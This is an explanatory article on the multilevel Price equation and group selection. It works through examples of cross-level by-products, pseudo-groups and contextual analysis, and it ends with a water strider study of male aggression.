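# When the Price equation reports group selection and fitness depends only on individual traits

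## What does the multilevel Price equation measure?

The Price equation is a formula in evolutionary theory for the change in the average value of a trait from one generation to the next. It separates the change due to selection from all other change. George Price published it in 1970 and extended it in 1972. When a population lives in groups, a second step splits the selection part into between-group and within-group components. Many biologists have read the between-group component as the amount of group selection, but since the 1980s others have objected that it can differ from zero when there is no group selection.

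Group selection is, roughly, natural selection that works through differences between groups and not only through differences between the individuals inside them. Biologists have invoked it mainly to explain altruism, which is behaviour that reduces an individual's own number of offspring and increases that of other members of its group. Selection inside a group works against altruists because they leave fewer offspring than its selfish members, but a group with many altruists may outgrow a group with few. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, recalls that biologists in the first half of the twentieth century often assumed that whatever benefits the individual also benefits its group and its species, and that the possible conflict between these interests became clear only around mid-century. The two-level equation measures selection within groups and selection between groups in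 the same units, which explains much of its appeal.

### Selection as a covariance

A trait, written z, is any property of an individual that one can express as a number, such as height. Yes-or-no properties also qualify. Okasha (2004), in *Multi-Level Selection, Covariance and Contextual Analysis*, gives brown-eyed organisms the value 1 and all others 0, so the average of z is the proportion with brown eyes. An individual's fitness is its expected number of offspring. Its relative fitness, written w, is its fitness divided by the average for the whole population, so w averages 1.

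The covariance of two quantities measures how much they vary together. It is the average, over the population, of the product of each individual's deviations from the two means. For fitness w and trait z, this equals the average of wz minus the product of the averages of w and z. The covariance is positive if individuals with high values of z tend to have high fitness, negative if they tend to have low fitness, and zero if there is no linear tendency either way.

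Suppose now that offspring have, on average, the same trait value as their parent. Each parent then counts in the next generation in proportion to its relative fitness, so the new average of the trait is the average of wz. Subtract the old average, z̄. Because w averages 1, z̄ is the same thing as the average of w times the average of z, and the difference is exactly the covariance:

Δz̄ = ave(wz) − z̄ = Cov(w, z)

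For example, four trees with heights of 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres might leave 0, 1, 1 and 2 offspring, respectively. Their average fitness is 1 and their average height is 2.5 metres. If the offspring grow to their parents' heights, the next generation averages 3.25 metres. The increase of 0.75 metres equals the covariance of fitness and height.

Price's full equation has a second term, the average of w times the difference in trait value between an individual's offspring and the individual. It covers whatever happens in transmission, from mutation to a change of environment, and it is zero when offspring match their parents on average. The covariance also equals the slope of the best-fitting straight line of fitness on the trait, multiplied by the variance of the trait. This holds however badly the line fits, so, as Gardner stresses, it does not assume that fitness really rises in a straight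 line.

### Dividing the population into groups

Suppose the population consists of groups of equal size. For each group, W is the average relative fitness of its members and Z is their average trait value. Fitness is still relative to the whole population, and the groups are equal in size, so W averages 1 over the groups and Z averages z̄.

The derivation needs one trick, which Wade (1985), in *Soft Selection, Hard Selection, Kin Selection, and Group Selection*, sets out in the language of gene frequencies. Start from Cov(w, z) = ave(wz) − z̄. Then subtract the average over groups of W times Z, and add it back:

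Cov(w, z) = [ave(wz) − ave(WZ)] + [ave(WZ) − z̄]

Take the second bracket first. It is the average product of group fitness and group trait, minus the product of their averages (1 and z̄), which makes it the covariance of W and Z across groups. As for the first bracket, inside any single group the average of wz minus WZ is the covariance of fitness and trait among that group's members. Averaged over all the groups, these covariances give the whole bracket. Hence:

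Cov(w, z) = Cov(W, Z) + average within-group Cov(w, z)

The first term on the right is the between-group term, and the second is the within-group term. If the groups differ in size, each must be weighted by its number of members, but the equation is otherwise the same.

An example with ten individuals, some of them altruists, in two groups of five shows what the two terms do. Each individual has a baseline of 3 expected offspring. An altruist has 2 fewer, but adds 4 to the expected offspring of each of the other four members of its group. Altruists have z = 1, and the others have z = 0.

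| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Altruists and others | 4 and 1 | 1 and 4 |
| Offspring per altruist | 13 | 1 |
| Offspring per non-altruist | 19 | 7 |
| Average offspring | 14.2 | 5.8 |
| Share of altruists before selection | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Share of altruists after selection | 0.73 | 0.03 |

The proportion of altruists falls in both groups. In the whole population it rises from 5 in 10 to 53 in 100, because group 1 contributes 71 of the 100 offspring. The between-group term is +0.126 and the within-group term is −0.096, and their sum is the observed rise of 0.03.

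None of this depends on the groups being real. Frank (1995), in *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics*, calls the division into subgroups arbitrary, and Okasha notes that the formula would work just as well if an investigator drew the boundaries at will. Suppose the same ten individuals, with the same numbers of offspring, are sorted on paper into a set of five altruists and a set of five non-altruists. The altruists then average 10.6 offspring and the non-altruists 9.4. The total is still 0.03, but all of it is in the between-group term because the trait does not vary within either set.

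Some critics have concluded that the equation is empty. Van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer's remark that one wins by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner accepts the comparison but replies that the remark is informative to someone who has never seen the game, and that the equation similarly defines selection, whereas a model of a particular population would predict its course. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, also defends the equation as a mathematical equivalence that is valuable for the separation it makes. Both replies seem right as far as they go. But if the equation is an identity, no observation could count against it, so any argument about it has to be about what its terms represent.

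### Why the terms looked like two kinds of selection

In 1972, Price applied his mathematics to reproductively isolated groups, with no migration between them. W. D. Hamilton, the founder of the theory of kin selection, extended this work in 1975. Khan's *Innate social aptitudes of man*, a summary of Hamilton's paper of the same name, describes how Hamilton treated whole groups as the units in Price's full equation. The covariance term then describes selection between groups, and the transmission term contains the change within each group, which Hamilton read as individual selection. One can apply the equation again to the change within groups, and so on down to selection among the genes within an organism.

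Hamilton used the split to find when altruism spreads. Suppose an altruist gives up k units of fitness and adds K units in total to the rest of its group, and F is the correlation in type between two randomly chosen members of the same group. If individuals join groups at random, F is zero and altruism declines, however large K is. Altruism increases only if K/k is greater than 1/F. In the ten-member example, K is 16, k is 2 and F is 0.2, so K/k is 8, which is above the threshold of 5. ProSocial World (2022), a non-profit organisation, suggests that Price and Hamilton saw group selection in so abstract a formula because it shows the disadvantage of altruism within groups, which was the problem group selection had to overcome.

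Wade applied the same partition to soft and hard selection. Under what geneticists call soft selection, each local group sends out a fixed share of the next generation, regardless of how well its members do. Group output then has no association with gene frequency, so the between-group term is zero, and Wade concluded that no group selection occurs. Under hard selection, groups whose members survive better send out more, and the term is generally not zero. He counted this as group selection even when no genotype's fitness depends on the frequencies of other genotypes in its group. He also did not require the within-group and between-group terms to have opposite signs, as they do for altruism. Animal and plant breeders who select both within and between groups usually find that the two terms have the same sign.

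Price, Hamilton and Wade shared the view, called the Price reading here, that group selection is variation in group fitness that is associated with group traits. Two limiting cases make this reading attractive, and Okasha presents both before rejecting it. If all groups have the same fitness, or if group fitness is uncorrelated with the group trait, it seems natural to deny that selection between groups is changing the trait, and the between-group term, Cov(W, Z), is zero. If all the members of each group are equally fit, there seems to be no selection among individuals within groups, and the within-group term is zero. (That term can also be zero when there is selection within groups, because selection may favour high values of the trait in some groups and low values in others.) These cases are good evidence that the terms give sensible results when one kind of difference is missing altogether.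 They don't show whether the between-group term is also zero when groups differ in fitness for reasons that have nothing to do with the groups themselves.

### What kind of group fitness, and what kind of change

"Group fitness" has two meanings in this literature. In multilevel selection 1 (MLS1), a group's fitness is the average or total number of offspring its members produce. In multilevel selection 2 (MLS2), it is the number of offspring groups the group founds. A group that produces many individuals who all stay together has higher MLS1 fitness but lower MLS2 fitness than a group that produces fewer individuals who split into several new groups. According to Okasha, the choice between the two depends on what one wants to explain. MLS1 accounts for changes in the frequency of different kinds of individuals in a population with groups, and MLS2 accounts for changes in the frequency of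 different kinds of groups.

Bourrat (2024), in *Independence and the Levels of Selection*, doubts that the distinction is fundamental. If groups cannot grow beyond some maximum size, a type of individual cannot keep multiplying for long without more groups to hold it, so over the long run the two counts must change together. On the interpretation he favours, the choice between them is a matter of convention. The dispute about the between-group term does not depend on this question. It falls entirely within MLS1, because W is by definition the average fitness of a group's members.

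The covariance also describes only selection, which is the change in the average trait within a generation as some individuals contribute more than others. The response to selection is the part of that change that reaches the next generation, and it depends on inheritance. If the tall trees in the earlier example owed their height to good soil, selection would still favour height, with the same covariance of 0.75, but seedlings scattered over ordinary ground would be no taller than the previous generation. Wade avoids this problem by using the frequency of a gene as the trait and assuming that reproduction itself does not change that frequency. For other traits, he says, the covariance describes selection only. The covariance also cannot be used to predict change over many generations, because next year's covariance depends on facts that are not in this year's equation.

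Okasha points out that Cov(w, z) can be positive even if z has no influence on fitness. If trees with deep roots survived drought better and also happened to grow tall, height would covary with fitness without helping the trees survive. Biologists often cannot test a causal claim directly and have to rely on the statistical relations it implies, so the covariance is still evidence that the trait matters, though a better measurement can overturn that evidence.

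The between-group term of the multilevel Price equation can be positive even when belonging to a particular group makes no difference to anyone's fitness. A group's fitness is the average of its members' fitnesses, and its trait is the average of their traits. If individuals with more of the trait are fitter wherever they live, a group that contains more of them will usually have higher average fitness. On the Price reading, this side effect of individual selection, called a cross-level by-product, would count as group selection. Okasha and others propose to remove it with contextual analysis, a regression that tests whether a group's average trait still predicts an individual's fitness once that individual's own trait is known. Defenders of the Price reading can answer that by group selection they mean differences in group output that are associated with group traits, whatever produces them.

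## How can groups differ in fitness when only individual traits matter?

The suspicion that a group may be fit merely because its members are fit predates the Price equation. Krupp (2024), in *Three Paths Through the Levels of Selection*, dates the modern dispute to 1962, when the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards proposed that animals regulate their own reproduction to keep the group's density in balance with its resources. George C. Williams attacked such explanations in his 1966 book *Adaptation and Natural Selection*, where he contrasted a fleet herd of deer with a herd of fleet deer. Fast deer escape predators more often than slow ones, so selection among individual deer is enough to explain why they run fast. A herd of fast deer has a high average speed and loses few members, but that average is only a consequence of selection among individuals.

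Williams called this a fortuitous group benefit. He kept the term "group adaptation" for a feature that benefits the group and evolved by selection among groups. Okasha (2012), in *Emergence, Hierarchy, and Top-Down Causation in Evolutionary Biology*, suggests the division of labour in some insect colonies as a likely example. Williams accepted that the adaptations of individuals can add up to high group fitness. But he thought that this sum could not benefit a group as much as an organisation adapted to the group's success.

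Okasha uses the deer to raise a problem for the Price equation. Suppose that fast deer are fitter than slow ones, that all herds are the same size, and that chance alone decides which deer live in which herd. A deer's fitness depends only on its own speed. Some herds will happen to contain more fast deer than others, and these herds will be fitter, so group fitness covaries with the group trait. Yet each deer would be just as fit in any other herd, whereas in the earlier example with altruists, everyone was better off in group 1.

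The philosopher Elliott Sober made a similar point in 1984 with height in place of speed. As Okasha reports the example, taller organisms are fitter and any two organisms of the same height are equally fit, whatever group they live in, so a group of tall organisms is fitter than a group of short ones. Sober concluded that differences in group fitness are not sufficient for group selection. Mayo and Gilinsky (1987) quote his 1984 rule that "Group selection should not be invoked, if individual selection suffices." Lorraine Heisler and John Damuth gave a more practical reason in 1987. When fitness depends only on an individual's own trait, one can predict how the population will evolve without knowing anything about its groups.

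The most extreme case comes from *A Philosopher Looks at the Units of Selection*, Sober's (2008) review of Okasha's book on the levels of selection. Sober imagines two herds of zebras, one all fast and the other all slow. The fast herd is less likely to go extinct. All the variation in fitness lies between the herds, so the within-group term is zero and the between-group term equals the whole change. On the Price reading, this is group selection with no individual selection, even though the herds may differ in fitness only because individual selection favours running fast. Sober had co-written a book defending multilevel selection ten years earlier, so his complaint does not come from a general hostility to group selection.

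These cases are hard to dismiss because each stipulates what causes fitness, so the argument doesn't depend on whether real deer benefit from being grouped with fast deer. If the between-group term can be large in a population where, by assumption, deer gain no such benefit, then the size of the term is not by itself evidence that they do.

### Cross-level by-products

Bourrat (2016), in *Generalizing Contextual Analysis*, traces the term "cross-level by-product" to the opening pages of Okasha's 2006 book, the one that Sober reviewed.

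A herd's average speed covaries with its fitness but does not contribute to it, as was the case with height among the deep-rooted trees. Sober calls this selection *of* a trait, as distinct from selection *for* it. He illustrated the distinction with a toy whose holes let only small marbles fall through. If all the small marbles are grey, the toy also sorts by colour, but colour has nothing to do with why they fall. In the deer population, there is likewise selection of fast herds, but the selection is for fast deer.

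Unlike the trees' root depth and height, which might be unrelated in another forest, an individual's trait and the average trait of its herd must be correlated, because the individual contributes to the average. Okasha notes that the only exception is a population in which every group has the same average. So a trait that affects individual fitness will normally be associated with fitness at the group level too, whether or not the groups themselves have any effect.

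Not every group-level association is a by-product, though, even if the properties of a group depend on the properties of its members. Okasha argues that this dependence shows only that some process among the members lies behind the association. That process need not be *selection* among the members. For example, the success of the group with four altruists depends entirely on what its members do for each other, but selection inside the group works against altruism, so individual selection cannot have produced the positive between-group term.

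A group trait is not a by-product merely because it is an average. Some biologists, including Elisabeth Vrba, have proposed that true group selection can act only on emergent properties of a group, such as a division of labour, and not on simple aggregates such as average speed. Okasha objects that the distinction is hard to draw and that its supporters have not explained why an aggregate could not affect fitness. The example of altruism supports him, because the share of altruists in a group is an aggregate, like the average speed of a herd, yet it makes a large difference to every member. The two cases differ in whether an individual with a given trait would do better or worse in a different group.

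### The by-product when fitness is a straight line

The size of the by-product is easy to calculate if fitness rises in a straight line with the individual's own trait. Let relative fitness be

w = a + bz

where a and b are the same for every individual in every group. The number b is the gain in relative fitness for each extra unit of the trait. Because the members of a group all follow this rule, their averages follow it too, so W = a + bZ. Adding a constant does not change a covariance, and multiplying by b multiplies it by b. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance. The two terms of the equation are therefore:

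Between-group term = Cov(a + bZ, Z) = b · Var(Z)

Within-group term = b · average within-group Var(z)

Together they equal b · Var(z), the total change due to selection. Dividing the first term by this total gives

share of the between-group term = Var(Z) / Var(z)

The gain b cancels out, so the between-group share is the same whether selection is strong or weak, and whether it favours the trait or opposes it. The share equals the proportion of the variation in the trait that lies between groups. When fitness depends only on individual traits in this way, the share measures only how individuals are sorted into groups, because the groups themselves have no effect on fitness.

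For example, a population might have two groups of four individuals, with traits (1, 1, 1, 0) in the first group and (1, 0, 0, 0) in the second. Individuals with trait 1 can expect 3 offspring, and those with trait 0 can expect 1. Average fitness is 2, so the relative fitnesses are 1.5 and 0.5, which gives a = 0.5 and b = 1. Of the 16 expected offspring, 12 have trait 1, so selection raises the average of the trait from 0.5 to 0.75, a total change of 0.25.

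The first group has an average trait of 0.75 and an average relative fitness of 1.25, while the second group's averages are 0.25 and 0.75. Each group differs from the population average by 0.25 in both trait and relative fitness, in the same direction, so the between-group term is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. The covariance of relative fitness and trait is 0.1875 inside each group, so the within-group term is 0.1875. Under the Price equation, a quarter of the change therefore counts as group selection. But in either group, an individual with trait 1 can expect 3 offspring and one with trait 0 can expect 1.

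The same eight individuals can be sorted in other ways, without any change in what each can expect:

| First group | Second group | Between-group term | Within-group term | Between-group share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0% |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 25% |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 100% |

The last row is Sober's two herds of zebras. The total is 0.25 in every row, because the same individuals leave the same offspring. If the within-group term measured the amount of individual selection, individual selection would be weaker in the second row than in the first and absent in the third. That is hard to believe, because the trait always gives an individual exactly 2 more offspring.

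Even the simplest possible relation between trait and fitness produces the by-product. Curved fitness functions, or fitness that depends on combinations of an individual's traits, can change its size. Some authors have looked for group selection in non-additive effects, in which the parts together do more or less than the sum of what they do separately. The example has no such effects, either within an individual or between individuals, but the between-group term is still positive.

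By-products can also pass from groups to individuals. Krupp describes a case, taken from Okasha, in which the "groups" are organisms and the "individuals" are the alleles, or gene variants, inside them. When an organism's trait affects how well it reproduces, the trait also affects how many copies of its alleles are passed on. Bourrat similarly treats the effect of group selection on members' fitness as a cross-level by-product.

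Suppose the groups in the example are still (1, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 0), but fitness now depends only on the group average, so that every member of the first group can expect 2.5 offspring and every member of the second 1.5. Within each group the trait makes no difference to fitness, so the within-group term is zero. Across the whole population, however, individuals with trait 1 average 2.25 offspring and those with trait 0 average 1.75, only because more of the individuals with trait 1 live in the first group. The trait therefore covaries with individual fitness, although an individual's own trait affects fitness only through its contribution to the group average.

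The between-group term is again 0.0625, the same as when fitness depended only on individuals, even though the causal arrangement is the opposite. This problem affects the within-group term less, because an advantage shared by every member of a group cancels out when the members are compared with each other. Nothing similar cancels the upward by-product, because averaging over a group preserves the differences between its members and those of other groups.

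### How much sorting chance produces

The by-product can appear even if groups do not attract similar individuals. Krupp remarks that "by chance alone" some groups will contain more high-fitness individuals than others. The magnitude of the effect depends on group size.

Suppose that groups of n individuals form at random from a large population. The average of n independent draws has a variance equal to the variance of a single draw divided by n. So the expected variance of Z is Var(z)/n, and the expected between-group share is

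Var(Z) / Var(z) = 1/n

In randomly assembled pairs, half of the change due to individual selection appears in the between-group term. The share is a tenth in groups of ten and a hundredth in groups of a hundred. The share of a quarter in the worked example is therefore what random assembly would produce, on average, in a large population with groups of four.

In a very small population the average is lower, because each fast deer in one herd leaves one fewer for the others. There are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight individuals go into the first group. In 36 of them the two groups have the same composition, so the share is zero. In 32 the split is three to one, as in the example, and in the remaining 2 the types are completely separated. The average share over all 70 is one seventh. With a hundred groups of four, it would be very close to a quarter.

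Real groups often contain relatives, or individuals that have settled near others like themselves. One can include this with F, the correlation between group members in Hamilton's condition for altruism. The variance of a group's average depends on all the pairings of its n members, including each member with itself. A member is perfectly correlated with itself, and those self-pairings make up 1/n of the total. The other pairings have a correlation of F. Hence:

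between-group share = 1/n + (1 − 1/n) · F

If F is zero, the between-group share of the variation is 1/n. If F is 1, every group contains a single type and the share is 100%, whatever the group size. In groups of five with an F of 0.2, as in the population of altruists, the share is 36%. If an asocial trait such as speed were distributed the same way and fitness rose linearly with it, 36% of the change in speed would count as group selection on the Price reading.

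Assortment of this kind also helps altruism spread, since it directs the benefits of altruism towards other altruists. But it doesn't affect the spread of an asocial trait, even when the between-group share is large. Moving the deer between groups would change that share without changing how many offspring each deer has.

### Pseudo-groups

Because the result depends on group size, the Price equation can report group selection even in a population with no real groups. Suppose a large population of deer does not live in herds. An observer who assigns the deer to pairs at random will find that about half of the selection on speed is between groups, while another who assigns the same deer, with the same speeds and offspring, to random sets of fifty will find about 2%.

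Shelton and Michod (2020), in *Group and individual selection during evolutionary transitions in individuality*, use the term pseudo-group for a set of individuals that someone has marked off as a group although membership doesn't affect anyone's fitness. They take the term from Peter Godfrey-Smith and Benjamin Kerr.

A pseudo-group can have real boundaries. Deer may live in herds with stable membership, and the herd may matter a great deal for, say, the spread of disease. But if a deer's chance of escape depends only on its own speed, the herd is still a pseudo-group with respect to speed. Whether a set of individuals is a pseudo-group therefore depends on the trait in question, so knowing who lives with whom is not enough to identify one.

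Godfrey-Smith (2006) asks more exactly which groups are real. In *Local Interaction, Multilevel Selection, and Evolutionary Transitions*, he argues that describing selection as multilevel requires dividing the population in a way that reflects some biological relation between its members. The obvious candidate is the relation "has its fitness affected by the character of". In standard models of altruism, all members of a group affect each other and nobody outside it, so this relation divides the population neatly into groups.

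Under the same relation, each of Williams's deer is in a group of one, because its fitness is affected by its own speed and not by any other deer's. Godfrey-Smith requires at least some groups to have more than one member, so this population does not meet his condition for multilevel selection. He presents the condition as necessary, not sufficient, but a necessary condition is enough to rule out multilevel selection when fitness depends only on individual traits.

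The biologist David Sloan Wilson and Sober had built a similar requirement into their definition of a group in 1998. For a given trait, an organism's "trait group" consists of the organisms whose trait affects its fitness, so it may belong to one group for body size and another for parental care. This definition excludes pseudo-groups. If no organism's speed affects another's fitness, there are no groups with respect to speed, and the two-level equation cannot be applied.

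The remedy works when groups make no difference at all, but it fails when they make even a very small one. Suppose that in the groups (1, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 0), being with others who have the trait is slightly beneficial, so that each member of the first group can expect 0.005 more offspring than before and each member of the second 0.005 fewer. These are now genuine trait groups, so we may apply the equation, and the between-group term is 0.063125. The group effect accounts for only 0.000625 of that, or about 1%, and the rest is the same by-product as before. This tiny effect changes the result from no group selection to group selection accounting for a quarter of the total change.

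Shelton and Michod make this objection in general terms, and report that Okasha also finds the jump problematic. If the pure case is one of individual selection, one would expect individual selection to fade out gradually as a group effect grows. A rule about what may count as a group cannot produce this gradual change, because it either includes the whole between-group term or excludes it. Separating the 0.000625 from the 0.0625 requires dividing the term itself.

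## Can contextual analysis separate the by-product from a group effect?

A biologist who has measured the height and root depth of the trees in the drought example can separate the effects of the two traits with multiple regression, which finds the linear formula that best predicts fitness from several traits. The coefficient of height is the difference in fitness that goes with an extra metre of height among trees with equally deep roots. If only root depth affects fitness, this coefficient is zero. Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold developed this approach to natural selection in 1983.

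Heisler and Damuth (1987), in *A method for analyzing selection in hierarchically structured populations*, extended it to populations that live in groups. They treated the average trait of a group as a further trait of each member, so that a deer has both its own speed and the average speed of its herd. Social scientists already used such "contextual" traits, for example to study whether students' results depend on the school they attend, and the method is still called contextual analysis. Heisler and Damuth meant it to show whether group membership is needed to explain differences in individual fitness and, if so, which properties of the group matter.

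With one trait and its group average, the regression is

w = a + β1z + β2Z + e

Here a is a constant and e is the residual, the part of an individual's fitness that the formula does not account for. β1 is the difference in relative fitness associated with one extra unit of the individual's own trait, among individuals whose groups have the same average trait. β2 is the difference associated with one extra unit of the group average, among individuals with the same trait value. A nonzero β2 indicates a group effect.

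For Williams's deer, β2 is zero. The herd's average speed helps predict a deer's fitness only when the deer's own speed is unknown. Okasha points out that this comes close to Sober's 1984 test of whether moving an organism to a group with a different average would change its chances of survival or reproduction.

The regression also divides up the change due to selection. To see how, substitute the formula for w into Cov(w, z). The constant drops out, and so does the residual, because the standard way of fitting a regression leaves a residual that is uncorrelated with z and Z. The covariance of z with itself is Var(z). The covariance of Z with z is Var(Z), since Z is the same for all members of a group and so covaries only with the group averages of z. This leaves

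Cov(w, z) = β1 · Var(z) + β2 · Var(Z)

In contextual analysis, β1 · Var(z) is the change due to individual selection and β2 · Var(Z) is the change due to group selection. The total is the same as in the Price equation, but the split between individual and group selection is generally different.

### How the two partitions are related

Lehtonen, in *The Price equation and the unity of social evolution theory*, expresses the multilevel Price equation in terms of the same regression coefficients. For groups of equal size this takes only a few steps. The members of a group all share the same Z, so the covariance of group fitness with Z across groups equals the covariance of individual fitness with Z across individuals. Substituting the regression formula for individual fitness gives

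Between-group term = Cov(β1z + β2Z, Z) = β1 · Var(Z) + β2 · Var(Z)

Subtracting this from the total leaves

Within-group term = β1 · [Var(z) − Var(Z)]

The expression in brackets is the average variance of the trait within groups, so β1 is the slope of fitness on the trait within groups, pooled over all groups. Dividing the between-group term by Var(Z) gives β1 + β2, the slope of the best-fitting line through the group averages. Therefore, β2 is the between-group slope minus the within-group slope.

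*Multilevel selection* (Goodnight 2005) plots relative fitness against the trait, with one line for the members of each group and another for the group averages. When fitness depends only on an individual's own trait, the line through the group averages runs parallel to the lines within groups. On the Price reading, there is group selection whenever the line through the averages is not flat, but in contextual analysis there is group selection only when that line is not parallel to the lines within groups.

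The part β1 · Var(Z) is the by-product, and it has the same form as the by-product b · Var(Z) found when fitness depends only on individual traits. The part β2 · Var(Z) is the group effect. The two methods differ only in that the Price equation adds the by-product to the group effect, while contextual analysis adds it to the within-group term.

Contextual analysis avoids the sudden jump that trait groups produce when a group effect is very small. In the population where membership of the first group added 0.005 offspring, β1 is 1 and β2 is only 0.01. If that benefit shrank to zero, β2 would shrink in proportion.

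The by-product can also be negative, as in the population of altruists. Within each group, an altruist has 6 fewer offspring than a non-altruist. The population average is 10, so β1 is −0.6. The two groups differ by 0.84 in average relative fitness and by 0.6 in their share of altruists, so the between-group slope is 1.4, and subtracting β1 gives a β2 of 2. Since Var(Z) is 0.09, the by-product is −0.054 and the group effect is 0.18, which add up to the Price equation's between-group term of 0.126. Individual selection against altruism lowers the fitness of groups with many altruists, so the between-group term is 30% smaller than the group effect.

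### Copied individuals and copied groups

The groups (1, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 0) had the same between-group term whether fitness depended on an individual's own trait or on the group average. The regression coefficients differ between the two cases. Suppose offspring are exact copies of their parents. In one case, individuals leave copies according to their own trait, as before. In the other, whole groups leave copies at a rate of 1 + 2Z per member, where Z is the group's average trait.

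| | Individuals copied on their own trait | Whole groups copied on their mean trait |
|---|---|---|
| Relative fitness of the two groups | 1.25 and 0.75 | 1.25 and 0.75 |
| Between-group term | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Within-group term | 0.1875 | 0 |
| β1 | 1 | 0 |
| β2 | 0 | 1 |
| β1 · Var(z) | 0.25 | 0 |
| β2 · Var(Z) | 0 | 0.0625 |

Each group's average trait and average fitness are the same in both cases, so group averages alone cannot distinguish the cases. The difference is within groups. When individuals leave copies according to their own trait, members with trait 1 do better than their groupmates with trait 0, whereas all groupmates do equally well when whole groups leave copies.

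An investigator who has both terms of the Price equation, and the variances of z and Z, can calculate β1 and β2 from them. So it isn't that the Price partition throws away the relevant evidence. The mistake would be to read the cause from the between-group term without comparing the two slopes. (The comparison needs at least some groups whose members differ, because in uniform groups z and Z are the same number for everyone.)

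Goodnight reports that he and his colleagues obtained the same results for general models in 1992. When fitness depends only on individual phenotype, which is how they defined hard selection, contextual analysis finds individual selection and no group selection. When fitness depends only on the group average, it finds the reverse.

For copied groups, the group effect is real even though the group's score is a plain average. Goodnight ran such an experiment in 1985 with thale cress, a small flowering plant. He grew it in populations of 16 and, in one treatment, used the three of nine populations with the largest average leaf area to start the next generation. He discarded the other six, including any large-leaved plants in them. This group effect does not require a new property to emerge from a group of plants, because Goodnight chose the populations by an average he had calculated himself.

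This supports Okasha's objection to the view that group selection can act only on emergent properties. Heisler and Damuth said their method clarifies the concept of emergence. The method tests for group properties that explain differences in individual fitness that the members' own traits don't, and an average can be such a property, just as a division of labour can.

### Leaving an individual out of its group's average

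There is a complication in small groups, where each individual makes up a large part of its own context. In a group of four, an individual with one extra unit of the trait raises the group average by a quarter of a unit. Bourrat objects that contextual analysis does not fully remove the by-product, because the effect of the group average on an individual's fitness includes the individual's effect on itself. The neighbour approach, which Okasha adapted from work by Leonard Nunney in 1985, avoids this by replacing the group average Z with X, the average trait of the *other* members:

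w = a + β3z + β4X + e

For groups of n individuals, Bourrat relates these coefficients to those of contextual analysis:

β3 = β1 + β2/n

β4 = β2 · (n − 1)/n

In the first equation, increasing an individual's own trait by one unit, with its neighbours held fixed, changes its fitness by β1 directly and by β2/n through the group average. The second coefficient is the part of the group average's effect that comes from the other n − 1 members. The change due to selection is now β3 · Var(z) + β4 · Cov(z, X).

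The altruists show why the self-effect matters. Being an altruist reduces an individual's offspring by 2, or 0.2 in relative fitness, but β1 is −0.6 because contextual analysis compares altruists and non-altruists in groups with the same proportion of altruists. In such a group, a non-altruist has one more altruistic neighbour than an altruist does, because an altruist is not its own neighbour. The non-altruist therefore has 6 more offspring, 2 from not being an altruist and 4 from the extra altruistic neighbour.

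The neighbour approach holds the neighbours fixed instead, and gives β3 = −0.2 and β4 = 1.6. Multiplied by the average of 10 offspring, these are the cost of 2 and the benefit of 16 in Hamilton's condition for the spread of altruism. Lehtonen explains why they match: the neighbour approach uses the same regression from which biologists derive the general form of Hamilton's rule. The three methods divide the same change of 0.03 as follows:

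| Method | Within-group or individual part | Group or neighbour part |
|---|---|---|
| Price equation | −0.096 | +0.126 |
| Contextual analysis | −0.15 | +0.18 |
| Neighbour approach | −0.05 | +0.08 |

For groups of more than one individual, β4 is zero exactly when β2 is zero. So contextual analysis and the neighbour approach always give the same answer on whether there is a group effect, and for the deer that answer is no. But the amount of change they attribute to a group effect can differ sharply.

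In the population where whole groups leave copies, the neighbour approach gives β3 = 0.25 and β4 = 0.75, so an individual's fitness depends mostly on its neighbours. But individuals with trait 1 and those with trait 0 have equally good neighbours on average, so Cov(z, X) is zero and the neighbours contribute nothing to the change. The neighbour approach attributes the whole change of 0.0625 to individuals, while contextual analysis attributes it to groups. Both attributions are arithmetically correct. The trait spreads because each individual that has it raises the average of its own group, and one can describe that as an effect of the individual or of the group.

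The better description depends on how selection works. If animals help or harm one another, the neighbour approach makes sense because it separates what an animal does for itself from what others do for it. If a breeder picks whole populations by their average, an individual's trait matters only as part of that average, and separating it from the average would misdescribe the process. Bourrat notes that Okasha makes a similar allowance for some emergent group traits. The difference between β1 and β3 is β2/n, so for a given β2 it shrinks as groups get larger.

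*Multilevel Selection and the Partitioning of Covariance* (Okasha 2004) compares three partitions and finds none wholly satisfactory. One can report group selection when fitness depends only on individual traits, and the other two can report it when all groups are equally fit, as under soft selection. Bourrat's later paper on independence argues that neither the multilevel Price equation nor two variants of contextual analysis define levels of selection that are independent of each other, even in a weak sense. This casts doubt on talk of separate forces at separate levels. But β2 could still show whether group membership makes a difference to an individual with a given trait, which is a narrower question.

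### Aggression in water striders

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Units and Levels of Selection*, contextual analysis is now the most widely used method in experimental and field studies of multilevel selection. *The Group-Level Consequences of Sexual Conflict in Multigroup Populations* (Eldakar and Gallup, 2011) uses it to study water striders, insects that live on the surface of streams. Aggressive males mate more than their local rivals, but their harassment of females can reduce the number of offspring the group produces.

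Eldakar and Gallup collected 136 water striders from a creek in Pennsylvania and brought them into the laboratory. They scored each male's aggression by how often it lunged at other striders, jumped on them or attempted to mate. They then took 30 males and 30 females that had been active in mating and put five of each sex in each of six pools. Three pools had low average aggression (3.8 to 5.0) and three had high average aggression (7.1 to 12.0).

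Some males in the low-aggression pools scored above 8, and two of the high-aggression pools contained males that scored zero. If the aggressive males had all been in some pools and the peaceful ones in others, a regression could not have separated the effect of a male's own aggression from that of his pool. The researchers also spread females with different mating tendencies evenly over the pools and standardised the food.

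Over three weeks, they estimated each pool's output by multiplying the number of eggs (adjusted so that all pools started equal) by the proportion that hatched and the proportion of young that survived. A male's fitness was his share of the pool's matings multiplied by the pool's output. The low-aggression pools produced an estimated 102.1 adults in total and the high-aggression pools 32.3.

A straight-line regression of male fitness on own aggression alone showed no significant trend (p = 0.314), and males with intermediate scores did best. Eldakar and Gallup then added the average aggression of the pool to the regression. More aggressive males had higher fitness when the pool average was held constant (coefficient 0.393, p = 0.044, in standard deviations), and equally aggressive males had lower fitness in more aggressive pools (−0.485, p = 0.015, in the same units).

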